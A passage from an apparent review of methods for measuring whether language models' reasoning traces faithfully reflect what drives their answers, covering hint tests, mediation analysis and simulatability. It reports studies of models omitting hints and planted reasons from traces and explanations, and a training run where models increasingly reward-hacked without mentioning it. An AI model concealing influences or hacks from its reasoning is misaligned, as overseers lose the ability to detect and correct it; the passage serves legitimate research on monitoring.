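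If the trace had mentioned the senior doctor too, the correlation would have been 0.73. If it had mentioned all four lines, the yes-or-no score would have been 100%, but the correlation would have been undefined because the mentions wouldn't vary. The highest possible correlation for these four lines is 0.85, when the trace mentions only the senior doctor's note. Mentioning the brother as well lowers it to 0.84, even though his heart attack changed the answer. Even sensible traces usually score below 1 because a mention is all or nothing, while shifts in the answer vary in size. The correlation is also calculated over a set of cases, so it can't be used to grade trace B alone.

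Siegel and colleagues applied the test to the Llama 2 models by inserting random adjectives and adverbs. In one example, the question was whether some horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. Adding "joyous" produced a shift of 0.7, and the model explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. This explanation counts in the model's favour because the test checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, not whether the argument makes sense. The table gives the results for the largest model when it reasoned before answering.

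| Task | Answer-changing words left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 37.2% | 0.304 |
| Multiple-choice questions about common sense | 28.8% | 0.038 |
| Finding which of two sentences defies common sense | 69.2% | 0.238 |

The multiple-choice explanations look most faithful in the middle column and least faithful in the last. They repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential and irrelevant words about equally often. The model copied the style of 20 sample explanations written by people, so this may reflect the samples as much as the model.

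The correlation requires access to answer probabilities. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes replacing the shift with a 1 if the answer changed and a 0 if it didn't. This simpler score predicts most of the variation in the original and still gives no credit for copying the prompt, but it ignores shifts that leave the answer unchanged. For the four lines above, it would be 0.

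*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers use an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, and measure how strongly the change in the answer probabilities correlates with whether the model's explanations mention the object. They tested eight models on two sets of pictures. The average correlations were 0.200 and 0.129 when the models reasoned first, and 0.303 and 0.264 when they answered before explaining.

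So the explanations that tracked influence better were the ones that couldn't have affected the answer, since the model had already given it. An explanation can therefore disclose what influenced an answer without the answer depending on that explanation. Part of the gap between the two conditions may come from noise, however. In a control test on one model, the editor processed each picture without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, this edit shifted the probabilities by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.138 for removing an object. When it answered first, the figures were 0.035 and 0.096. More than half of the average shift in the reasoning-first condition therefore had nothing to do with the missing object, and no explanation could have tracked that part by mentioning the object.

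The yes-or-no version of the picture test was nearly useless. Its averages were all between 0.89 and 0.96, because an explanation fails only if the answer changes and the explanation omits the object. If 5% of answers change, a model that never mentions the object still scores 0.95.

### Sampling the same question many times

A model that leaves out a hint on one attempt may include it on another. Zaman and Srivastava used this to test their view that many omissions reflect incomplete traces, not unfaithful ones. On an ordinary hint test, at least 80% of the traces from three small models failed to disclose the hint, whatever the task or hint. They then had each model answer every question 128 times. For each question, let *n* be the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer and *c* the number of those that also disclosed the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that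 at least one of *k* samples drawn from the *n* discloses it:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that none of the *k* samples discloses the hint. If 10 of 100 samples disclose it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84.

When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma 3 model reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. The other two models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. All three models' scores barely changed as *k* increased with two other hints, one in the question's metadata and one that marked the suggested option with black squares. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with more samples under every hint, and improved most under the professor's opinion.

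Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge two explanations for the rise. The hint may shape the reasoning in every run, with the model only sometimes writing it down. Or the model may be faithful only occasionally, in which case drawing more samples just raises the chance of including a faithful run. They favour the first explanation for three reasons: the score rises steadily with *k*, the growth differs between kinds of hint when occasional faithfulness should make it similar, and their separate experiments found that traces that never mention a hint can still carry some of its influence to the answer.

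Neither the steady rise nor the difference between hints is convincing evidence. The formula makes the score rise with *k* whenever any sample discloses the hint, whatever caused the disclosure. If every question had the same disclosure rate, a rate of 13% would bring the score to 0.9 at *k* = 16. At a rate of 0.1%, the score would be under 0.02, which would look flat on a graph. The curves therefore show that models disclose some hints far more often than others, but they don't show what happened in the silent runs. The separate experiments are better evidence because they tested silent traces directly.

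Drawing many samples also magnifies scoring errors. If no trace disclosed the hint but a judge wrongly marked 5% of them as disclosing it, faithful@16 would be 0.56. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reading, only 36% of the disclosures their judge reported were real, and the judge missed most of the real ones. The flat lines suggest that false positives were rare for the metadata and black-square hints, but they may have been more common for the professor hint.

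Whichever explanation is right, a patient's doctor normally sees one trace, so faithful@1 is the figure that matters to them. An investigator who can rerun the model might generate sixteen new traces for the same patient and find one that mentions the senior doctor. That would be a good reason to remove the note and see whether the answer changes.

### Planted reasons and later explanations

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* reverses the hint test by putting the influence in the trace. The researchers asked a model for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted a reason in its trace to leave out an item that almost always appears. The reasons ranged from extreme, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, to plausible, such as avoiding him because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. They then asked the model why it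 hadn't mentioned the item.

Without a planted reason, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. The next table shows how often they still included it with one planted, and how often they acknowledged the planted reason when asked.

| Model | Item still listed: extreme reason | Item still listed: plausible reason | Reason acknowledged: extreme | Reason acknowledged: plausible |
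|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text clearly influenced the lists, but the models mostly gave other explanations for the missing item, for example that they wanted to cover a range of scientific fields. A reply counted as an acknowledgement only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so the reported rates are probably too low. The rates may also include lists that still contained the item. The researchers describe asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, yet they report 30,000 replies to it, one for every list with a planted reason. If the rates cover all of these replies, DeepSeek-R1 may have acknowledged the plausible reason in as many as 63% of the cases where it left the item out. The same correction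 gives only 7% for extreme reasons, so the main finding still holds.

These rates come from the models' later explanations to the user, whereas the rates in hint tests come from traces. Here the trace did contain the reason Einstein was missing, but the explanation left it out. This fits the gap between traces and final replies in *Lie to Me*, and it suggests that asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading its trace. The models were also least forthcoming about the extreme reasons, which an overseer would most want to know about. In the hint tests, by contrast, traces mentioned the rule-breaking hints most often.

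### A penalty on the written reasoning

Training can remove the disclosures that these tests check for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the training grades a task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking these shortcuts or by not writing about them.

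In this run, the model increasingly hacked without mentioning it in the trace. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

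Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked hacking only by searching traces for the usual words would have concluded that hacking was declining.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

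A trace may not stay informative through training, even if the training grades only the answers. *Lie to Me* reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models for answers they could get by exploiting hints, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A hospital that measured its diagnostic model's disclosure rate before training would therefore need to measure it again afterwards, even if the training graded only the diagnoses.

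## The share of an effect that passes through the trace

Trace B carries some of the influence of the senior doctor's note without mentioning the note. Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as a trace, and how much bypasses it.

### Direct and indirect effects

The method compares answer probabilities for different pairings of prompt and trace. For the heart patient, it gives three effects:

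| Effect | What the experimenter compares | Change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Note with trace B, against no note with trace A | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Natural direct | Note with trace A, against no note with trace A | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Natural indirect | No note with trace B, against no note with trace A | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |

"Natural" means that the model would write both traces itself, one with the note and one without. An experimenter could instead use one fixed trace with both prompts, which would give a "controlled" direct effect, but this has no corresponding indirect effect.

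The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.50, less than the total effect of 0.70, because the note and trace B interact. The mediation fraction is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. It is 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%, if we leave the interaction out, and 0.50 / 0.70, or 71%, if we credit the interaction to the trace.

Statisticians use both versions, sometimes under the same name. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to split a total effect exactly. For the heart patient, these would be 0.20 direct plus 0.50 indirect, or 0.40 direct plus 0.30 indirect. The paper's introduction defines the natural indirect effect as the effect of changing the intermediate step while the cause stays in place, which would be 0.50 here. Zaman and Srivastava measure it with the hint absent from the prompt, which corresponds to the 0.30 version. Readers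 therefore need the formula to interpret a reported "natural indirect effect".

Kawakami and Tian (2026) point out in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* that the fraction can also depend on the direction of the change. Suppose an auditor starts with the note in the prompt and asks what removing it would do. The total effect is now −0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50, so the fraction is 71%, compared with 43% for adding the note under the same definition.

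Their extreme example models the severity of heart disease as cigarettes multiplied by blood pressure, where smoking one cigarette raises blood pressure from 0 to 1. If someone starts smoking but their blood pressure stays at 0, they get no heart disease, so the harm of starting seems to pass entirely through blood pressure. If a smoker quits but their blood pressure stays at 1, all the harm disappears, so the benefit of quitting seems not to pass through blood pressure. Kawakami and Tian propose versions of the two effects that give the same split in both directions. For the note, averaging the two directions gives 57%, the same as dividing the interaction equally between the note and the trace.

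Hints that come in degrees can cause a similar problem. One of the paper's models has a cause with three levels, which could correspond to "the senior doctor suspects no", no note, and "the senior doctor suspects yes". The effect of moving from the bottom level to the middle is entirely direct, and the effect of moving from the middle to the top passes entirely through the intermediate step. Yet the effect of moving straight from the bottom to the top seems to pass entirely through the intermediate step. For causes that vary continuously, the paper avoids this problem by adding up the direct and indirect effects of many tiny changes.

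Researchers often calculate only the total and direct effects, then subtract to get the indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects then always add up to the total, so the match isn't evidence that either is right. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which traces an AI agent's results back to its earlier actions, makes this point about its own earlier version, which reported a match to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. That result tested only the computer's subtraction. A better check uses an artificial chain of actions in which exactly half of the first action's effect must pass through later ones. The method correctly attributes 0.25 of a total effect of 0.50 to the path through later actions.

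### When the fraction stops being a share

The two effects can work against each other. Suppose a different note directly raises the probability of "yes" by 0.30 but also makes the model write a more cautious trace, which lowers that probability by 0.10. If the two effects don't interact, the total effect is 0.20 and the mediation fraction is −50%. If instead the note directly lowers the probability by 0.10 and the trace raises it by 0.30, the fraction is 150%. These figures are correct, but neither is a share in the ordinary sense, so in such cases it is clearer to report the two effects separately.

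The fraction is also unstable when the total effect is small. If the indirect effect is 0.02 and the total is 0.04, the fraction is 50%, but an error of 0.03 in the estimated total could change it to 29% or 200%.

This makes it risky to average the fractions across patients. Suppose one patient has an indirect effect of 0.30 and a total effect of 0.70, and another has an indirect effect of −0.10 and a total effect of 0.02. Their fractions are 43% and −500%, which average to −229%. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives a more sensible 28%, but this figure doesn't show that the trace pushed the two patients' answers in opposite directions.

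### What an experimenter can control

In studies of people, estimates of direct and indirect effects usually rest on untestable assumptions. Breum and colleagues, for example, use trial data to study whether eating peanuts in infancy affects peanut allergy, and through which immune markers. Researchers can randomise who eats peanuts, but not the levels of the immune markers. If an unmeasured trait affects both the markers and the allergy, the effect of eating peanuts may seem to pass through the markers when it doesn't.

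A deeper problem with the direct effect is that it depends on the outcome for a child who eats peanuts but has the immune markers the same child would have had without eating peanuts, and no child can be in both situations. Researchers therefore have to assume that the outcome under one treatment is independent of the markers under the other. Breum and colleagues note that even an experiment can't verify this assumption. Without it, the data may only narrow the effect to a range.

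With a language model, an experimenter can create the missing case by putting trace A after the prompt with the note. Because the experimenter sets both the prompt and the trace, no unmeasured trait can influence both the trace and the answer. Any randomness in the answer comes from new draws, independent of those that produced the trace. The assumptions that are hardest to defend in medicine therefore hold by design.

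Another difficulty, besides the need to average over many traces, is that a trace moved to a different prompt may be text the model would never have written there. For example, a trace that discusses the senior doctor's opinion makes little sense if the prompt contains no such opinion. Researchers therefore tend to move only traces that don't mention the hint, so their results apply only to those traces.

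Many traces also end with a verdict, such as "so the answer is yes". The model may simply copy that line after the move, in which case a large indirect effect would reveal little about the reasoning before it. Traces A and B don't have this problem because neither includes a verdict.

Finally, a direct effect doesn't mean that the model ignored the trace. When the experimenter pairs the note with trace A, the model processes the two together, and the note may lead it to give more weight to the flat ST segment. Any resulting change in the answer counts as part of the direct effect.

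### Silent traces that still carry the hint

In 2024, Paul and colleagues applied mediation analysis to traces by changing the question instead of adding a hint. For example, they replaced Vulcan with Neptune in a question about whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan. They measured how far accuracy fell when a model got the original question with the trace for the altered one (the indirect effect), and when it got the altered question with the original trace (the direct effect).

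| Model | Task | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | School maths | 56.3 points | 1.0 points |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 21.0 points | 30.0 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes-or-no questions needing several facts | 15.3 points | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4 | Yes-or-no questions needing several facts | 40.0 points | 22.2 points |

The stronger model depended on its trace less in maths but more in the yes-or-no questions. These models are now old, but the results are a reason not to treat the balance between the two effects as a fixed property of a model.

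Zaman and Srivastava used the same method to test whether a trace that never mentions a hint can still carry its influence. One of their questions asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model wrote that the path must be complete, or "closed", and answered correctly. With a hint in the question's metadata, it wrote that the path must be "unobstructed", and concluded that it must be open. The second trace omits the hint, but the hint seems to have led the model to a bad argument.

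The experiment covered three small models and three sets of questions. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect on the hinted answer differed clearly from zero for every model on every set. The balance between the direct and indirect effects depended on the hint.

| Hint | Which effect was usually larger | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | Often about equal | Direct effect larger for Gemma 3 4B on two tasks, indirect effect larger for Llama 3 8B on two tasks |
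| The answer in the question's metadata | Direct | Indirect effect negative for Qwen-3-32B on both of its tasks |
| Black squares marking an option | Indirect | Too few usable traces from Llama 3 8B on two tasks |

Zaman and Srivastava attribute the difference to how openly each hint gives the answer. The metadata states the answer, so the model can copy it and write a justification. The black squares are subtler, so the model may use them while it reasons. This is plausible, but they tested only three hints, which differ in other ways too.

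For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the larger models, all three hints had a clear indirect effect on both tasks. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger model that is also a reasoning model, the professor's opinion had a clear indirect effect on the yes-or-no questions. On the science questions, all of Qwen's traces used words from the hint, so there were no silent traces to test.

Qwen's negative result with the metadata hint is harder to interpret. When the experimenters moved its hinted traces to the prompt without the hint, the hinted answer became less likely than it had been with the original traces. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a reasoning model's trace may suppress a hint of this kind. If so, a reader of the trace would expect the model to resist the hint, even though the hint's direct effect was to make the hinted answer more likely. However, they measured the indirect effect only without the hint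 in the prompt. When the hint is present, the same traces might make the hinted answer more likely, since the traces and the hint can interact.

The finding that silent traces can carry a hint's influence seems sound, but the size of the effect is less certain. The sample traces in the paper end by stating an answer, so if the transplanted traces did too, some of the indirect effect may come from the model copying that answer. The result for Llama 3 8B may also be based on very few cases. With the professor's hint, only 16 of its 150 silent traces on the yes-or-no questions and 24 of 175 on one of the science sets had enough text to use in a related test. Most of the rest were empty or contained only end markers.

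The paper also concludes that traces can work by making the other options less likely, as well as by making the hinted option more likely. These effects are nearly the same. If the model gave probability only to the listed options, any gain for the hinted option would equal the combined loss for the others. The two effects can differ only because the model gives some probability to text that isn't an option.

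Zaman and Srivastava used a method called the logit lens to translate the network's intermediate results into words and see where the hint was active. Words such as "professor" appeared in the translations while the network was generating traces that didn't contain them. This often happened at the start of numbered steps, at words such as "however", and near the word "answer". The logit lens can't establish that these internal signals changed the answer, so they also needed the mediation experiment.

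Macar and colleagues studied how a hint's influence builds up along a trace. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. This threshold also excludes total effects too small to give a stable fraction. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, added the first sentence of the trace after it, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

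The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as the transplanted text grew longer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. If the model had merely copied an answer from the last line, the hinted answer would have suddenly become more common when that line was added.

However, they selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. A trace that argues for an answer will probably make that answer more likely as the argument goes on, even without a hint. Comparing these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would help to separate the two explanations. Their better evidence for a nudge is that, across all the traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, was 30% less common with a hint than without one.

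They also studied an influence that models almost never mention, the name on a CV. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers grouped similar sentences from thousands of traces, measured how each kind of sentence affected the decision, and compared how often each kind appeared with each name. Describing the candidate as overqualified, for example, made an interview less likely. The names changed which kinds of sentence the model wrote, and these changes helped explain its bias.

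This gives a simple way to estimate the effect of one indirect route. If a name makes the sentence calling the candidate overqualified 10 percentage points more common, and writing that sentence lowers the chance of an interview by 20 points, then the name lowers that chance by about 2 points through this route. An employer could find this pattern across many traces but not in a single one.

### Whether the trace contains what the answer needs

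A mediation experiment needs a particular change to the prompt, so it can only measure influences that someone thought to test. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any prompt. They require three things of a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: the trace alone is enough to predict the answer. In symbols, H(answer | trace) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain.
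- Completeness: for someone who already has the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, or I(prompt; answer | trace) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The paper treats these as independent properties.

To measure sufficiency, a second model reads the trace and the researchers calculate how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two, they use masking, which stops the network from looking back at part of the text when it answers:

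completeness gap = D(normal answers ‖ answers with the prompt masked)

necessity = D(normal answers ‖ answers with the trace masked)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A faithful trace should have a small completeness gap and high necessity. In the heart-disease example, if masking trace B has the same effect as blanking it, necessity is only about 0.01. If the model would say "yes" with probability 0.60 from trace B alone, instead of the usual 0.90, the completeness gap is about 0.23, so trace B would do badly on both measures.

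In these measures, the mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt, but the network could still use the prompt when it processed the trace. Information about the note could therefore reach the answer through the network's internal states at the trace's tokens, even if the text of the trace never mentions the note. The transplant experiments block this indirect route as well as the direct one, because they remove the note from the prompt.

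The second pair of measures uses gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the model's score for its answer. The researchers add up the sizes of the gradients for the prompt, the trace and the answer, then calculate the prompt's and the trace's shares of the total. If the trace is faithful, its share should be large and the prompt's should be small. But a longer trace may get a larger share just because it has more tokens. The two shares also aren't independent evidence, since one tends to fall when the other rises.

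Jia and colleagues tested the measures on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces did, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The masking measure of necessity wrongly ranked the distilled model higher, by a statistically significant margin.

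They conclude that this measure is biased and unreliable by itself. But its result may be correct as a measure of necessity. Masking the trace leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that openly follows the hint could still give the same answer without its trace. Such a model would disclose the hint often but depend very little on its trace. According to the paper, a trace can have one of the three properties without the others, so a test of disclosure can't show whether a measure of necessity is right. The comparison also involved only two models, so a random ranking would have had an even chance of being correct.

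The masking measure of completeness has a different weakness. The same drop in probability gives a larger divergence when a model is nearly certain of its answer. A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a divergence of about 0.07, but a drop from 0.59 to 0.50 gives only 0.016. In one trained model, the measure rose and fell with the model's certainty, which made it hard to interpret. The gradient measure changed more smoothly, so Jia and colleagues rely mainly on gradients.

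As a further check, they trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a professor's guess in the prompt, which was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model followed the guess but rarely mentioned it. They then tried four changes to the training, most of which kept the model from learning direct links between prompt and answer. All four made the model mention the guess more often, and the entropy and gradient measures also improved.

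For these models, they also changed the guess in the prompt or in the trace and compared how much each edit moved the answer:

balance = (effect of the trace edit − effect of the prompt edit) / (sum of the two effects)

The balance runs from −1, when only the prompt matters, to 1, when only the trace does. It fell steadily below zero under ordinary training and stayed near or above zero with three of the four changes. This is better evidence than the comparison of two models, because the researchers deliberately changed the effect's route and several measures changed as expected.

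A model can disclose a shortcut and still take it, though. Models trained to repair faulty programs often wrote a table of the right outputs for the tests they could see, and they kept doing so under every training method. Three of the four changes made this cheating much more visible in the trace.

### Whether each step depends on the reasons it gives

A step in the trace should depend on the earlier steps that logically support it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measures how much each step depends on anything else. A separate language model first lists the earlier steps that support each step. In the perimeter problem, the step that found the hypotenuse supports the last step, but the one that restated the question does not.

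The researchers then calculate the probabilities of each step's words under three conditions: with all the earlier steps, with only the supporting steps, and with no earlier steps. The prompt is present each time. These give two amounts of dependence:

supported = D(with only the supporting steps ‖ with no earlier steps)

unsupported = D(with all earlier steps ‖ with only the supporting steps)

unfaithfulness = unsupported / (unsupported + supported)

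Suppose the probability of "30" is 0.95 with the full trace, 0.90 with only the supporting step and 0.40 with neither. If we treat everything other than "30" as one alternative, the unsupported dependence is about 0.017 and the supported dependence about 0.55, so the unfaithfulness score is 3%. Summing each amount over all the steps before dividing gives a score for the whole trace.

To test the scores, the researchers gave models private information and told them not to acknowledge it. In one condition, they gave the model its own earlier answer and said that an expert agreed with it. In another, they gave it an outline of the reasoning. The earlier answer should mainly affect the answer step, while the outline should affect the whole trace. The table gives the results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

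| Score | Task | No private information | Answer supplied | Outline supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer step | Competition maths | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Answer step | Questions combining several facts | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Whole trace | Competition maths | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Whole trace | Questions combining several facts | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

The outline raised scores substantially on the questions combining several facts, as the researchers expected, but only slightly in maths. On a harder set of maths problems, it raised the whole-trace score by 0.8 percentage points, and each of the two scores compared had a standard error of about 0.4.

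It isn't obvious why supplying the answer should raise the score, since the information is in the prompt and the formulas compare only earlier steps. One possible reason is that it lowers the denominator. If the private answer raised the probability of answering "30" without any steps from 0.40 to 0.70, the supported dependence would fall from 0.55 to 0.12, and the score would rise from 3% to 13% with no change in the unsupported dependence. Like the mediation fraction, this score can change a lot when its denominator is small.

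The method also depends on the language model used to label which steps support which. Three such models produced closely matching links, and the whole-trace scores based on those links ranged from 19.2% to 20.9%. The score is therefore reasonably repeatable, but all three models could make the same mistakes.

Training has so far improved the score only modestly. One round of ordinary training on correct answers raised a smaller model's whole-trace score in maths from 17.3% to 19.8%. A version designed to favour supported steps reached 19.7%. When the researchers also removed steps that didn't lead to the answer, the score was 18.3%.

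A good score on this measure wouldn't show that trace B is faithful. If each step in its discussion of the ST segment and the chest pain followed logically from the last, the trace could score close to zero even though the model wrote it because of the note. The note is in the prompt in all three conditions, so comparing them doesn't measure its effect.

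## Whether the trace helps a reader predict the model

People often read an explanation to learn what to expect next. If a doctor knows that a diagnostic model output "yes" because of a flat ST segment, the doctor can guess that it would output "no" for a similar patient whose ST segment is normal. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The simulatability of a trace is how well an observer can make such predictions after reading it.

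### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, an observer receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output for that same input. But explanations tend to reveal the answer. A trace that ends "so heart disease is likely" makes the prediction trivial, whatever the rest contains.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that about 85% of the explanations people had written for one set of common-sense questions gave the answer away. Their score allows for this by sorting explanations according to whether an observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone:

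score = ½ × (gain when the explanation gives the answer away + gain when it does not)

The gain is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and raise accuracy by 0.30, while the other ten lower it by 0.10. The plain average gain is 0.26, but the adjusted score is only 0.10 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

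In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, the model's answer and the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a changed input. Repeating the original answer in the explanation doesn't help the observer, who has already seen it.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues have an observer make each counterfactual prediction without the explanation and then again with it. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

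NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A score of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanation, 0 means the explanation made no difference on average, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse overall.

Suppose an observer has to predict the model's answers for 20 variants of the heart patient, such as an older man or one with high cholesterol. The observer gets 12 right without the trace and 14 right with it. Accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so the NSG is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

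This is a net figure, so the trace might have corrected five predictions and made three others wrong. It is also unstable when the observer already predicts well. One extra correct prediction raises it by 0.125 for an observer who started with 12 right, but by 0.50 for one who started with 18.

The result also depends on the choice of variants. If they differ too much from the original, predicting the model's answers requires knowledge that the explanation was never meant to provide. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

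The variants can also all share the factor that a trace leaves out. Suppose the senior doctor's note stays in the prompt for all 20 variants, and only the patient's details change. Trace B could then score well without mentioning the note, because it describes how the model treats the ST segment and the chest pain. Removing the note would expose the omission, because the model would say "no" when someone who had read trace B would probably still expect "yes".

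### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven public datasets, including medical records, income data and trolley problems. For most datasets, both questions in a pair came from real records that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers.

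Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy. The gains were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave NSGs of 11.0% to 36.5%. Most of the tests used explanations addressed to the user, written before the answer in some cases and after it in others. Tests with reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

The averages combine widely varying results. Across models, the NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the trolley problems, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations didn't help at all. Larger Qwen 3 models scored higher, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

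Part of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be fully predictable. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly and estimated that the best score an observer could achieve was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall and a seventh of Gemma's.

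Some explanations misled all five observers. The reported rates range from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest Qwen model. If these figures include cases that every observer would have got wrong without the explanation, they somewhat overstate how often explanations misled all five.

The clearest example is a trolley problem given to GPT-5.2. If the car continued straight, four men would die, and if it swerved, four women would. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices kill the men, so the principle can't explain them both, but a preference for sparing women could. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the model's explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

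This example is not typical of the misleading cases. In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant information, and were not hiding social bias.

### Predicting the model and doing its task

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg warned against judging faithfulness by how well people perform when given an explanation. They imagined a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

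The usual reply is that these users are trying to find the correct answer, while an observer in a simulation test is trying to predict the model's answer, even if it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss forward simulation separately, as a way to test fidelity when an explanation can't produce decisions by itself.

The reply is sound only if predicting the model's answer is a different task from finding the correct one. If a model is right 90% of the time, an observer can ignore the explanation, work out the correct answer and still predict the model 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that this strategy would score only 50%.

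That precaution may not be enough when the observer is a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) balanced its cases the same way, though it tested explanations of text classifiers rather than reasoning traces. On several datasets, observers given only the task description and class names scored above 70%. Always giving the correct answer would score only 50%, so these observers must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

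Explanations added little to this, even when their quality varied greatly. One method associated the class "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Observers scored 0.712 with both. Poché and colleagues suspect that the observers mostly solved the task themselves, but accept that this doesn't prove the observers didn't use the explanations.

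Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops observers from solving the task directly, but it also lets an explanation score well by revealing what a label means. A dummy explanation that only linked "Class_0" to the word "surgeon" outscored every real method of the same type, though it gave no information about how the classifier worked.

The first problem affects NSG less, because NSG subtracts the observer's accuracy without the explanation. But the observer may also learn about the task from the explanation. An observer who learns from it that high blood glucose suggests diabetes will get better at predicting any sensible model, including models that didn't produce the explanation.

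The reply also does not rule out a more misleading heat map, one that highlights punctuation whenever small changes to the input would alter the model's answer. Observers could learn this signal and predict the model very well, even though the highlighted punctuation would be irrelevant to its reasoning. Good predictions therefore do not prove faithfulness, even when the observer is predicting the model rather than doing its task.

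### Explanations that caused nothing

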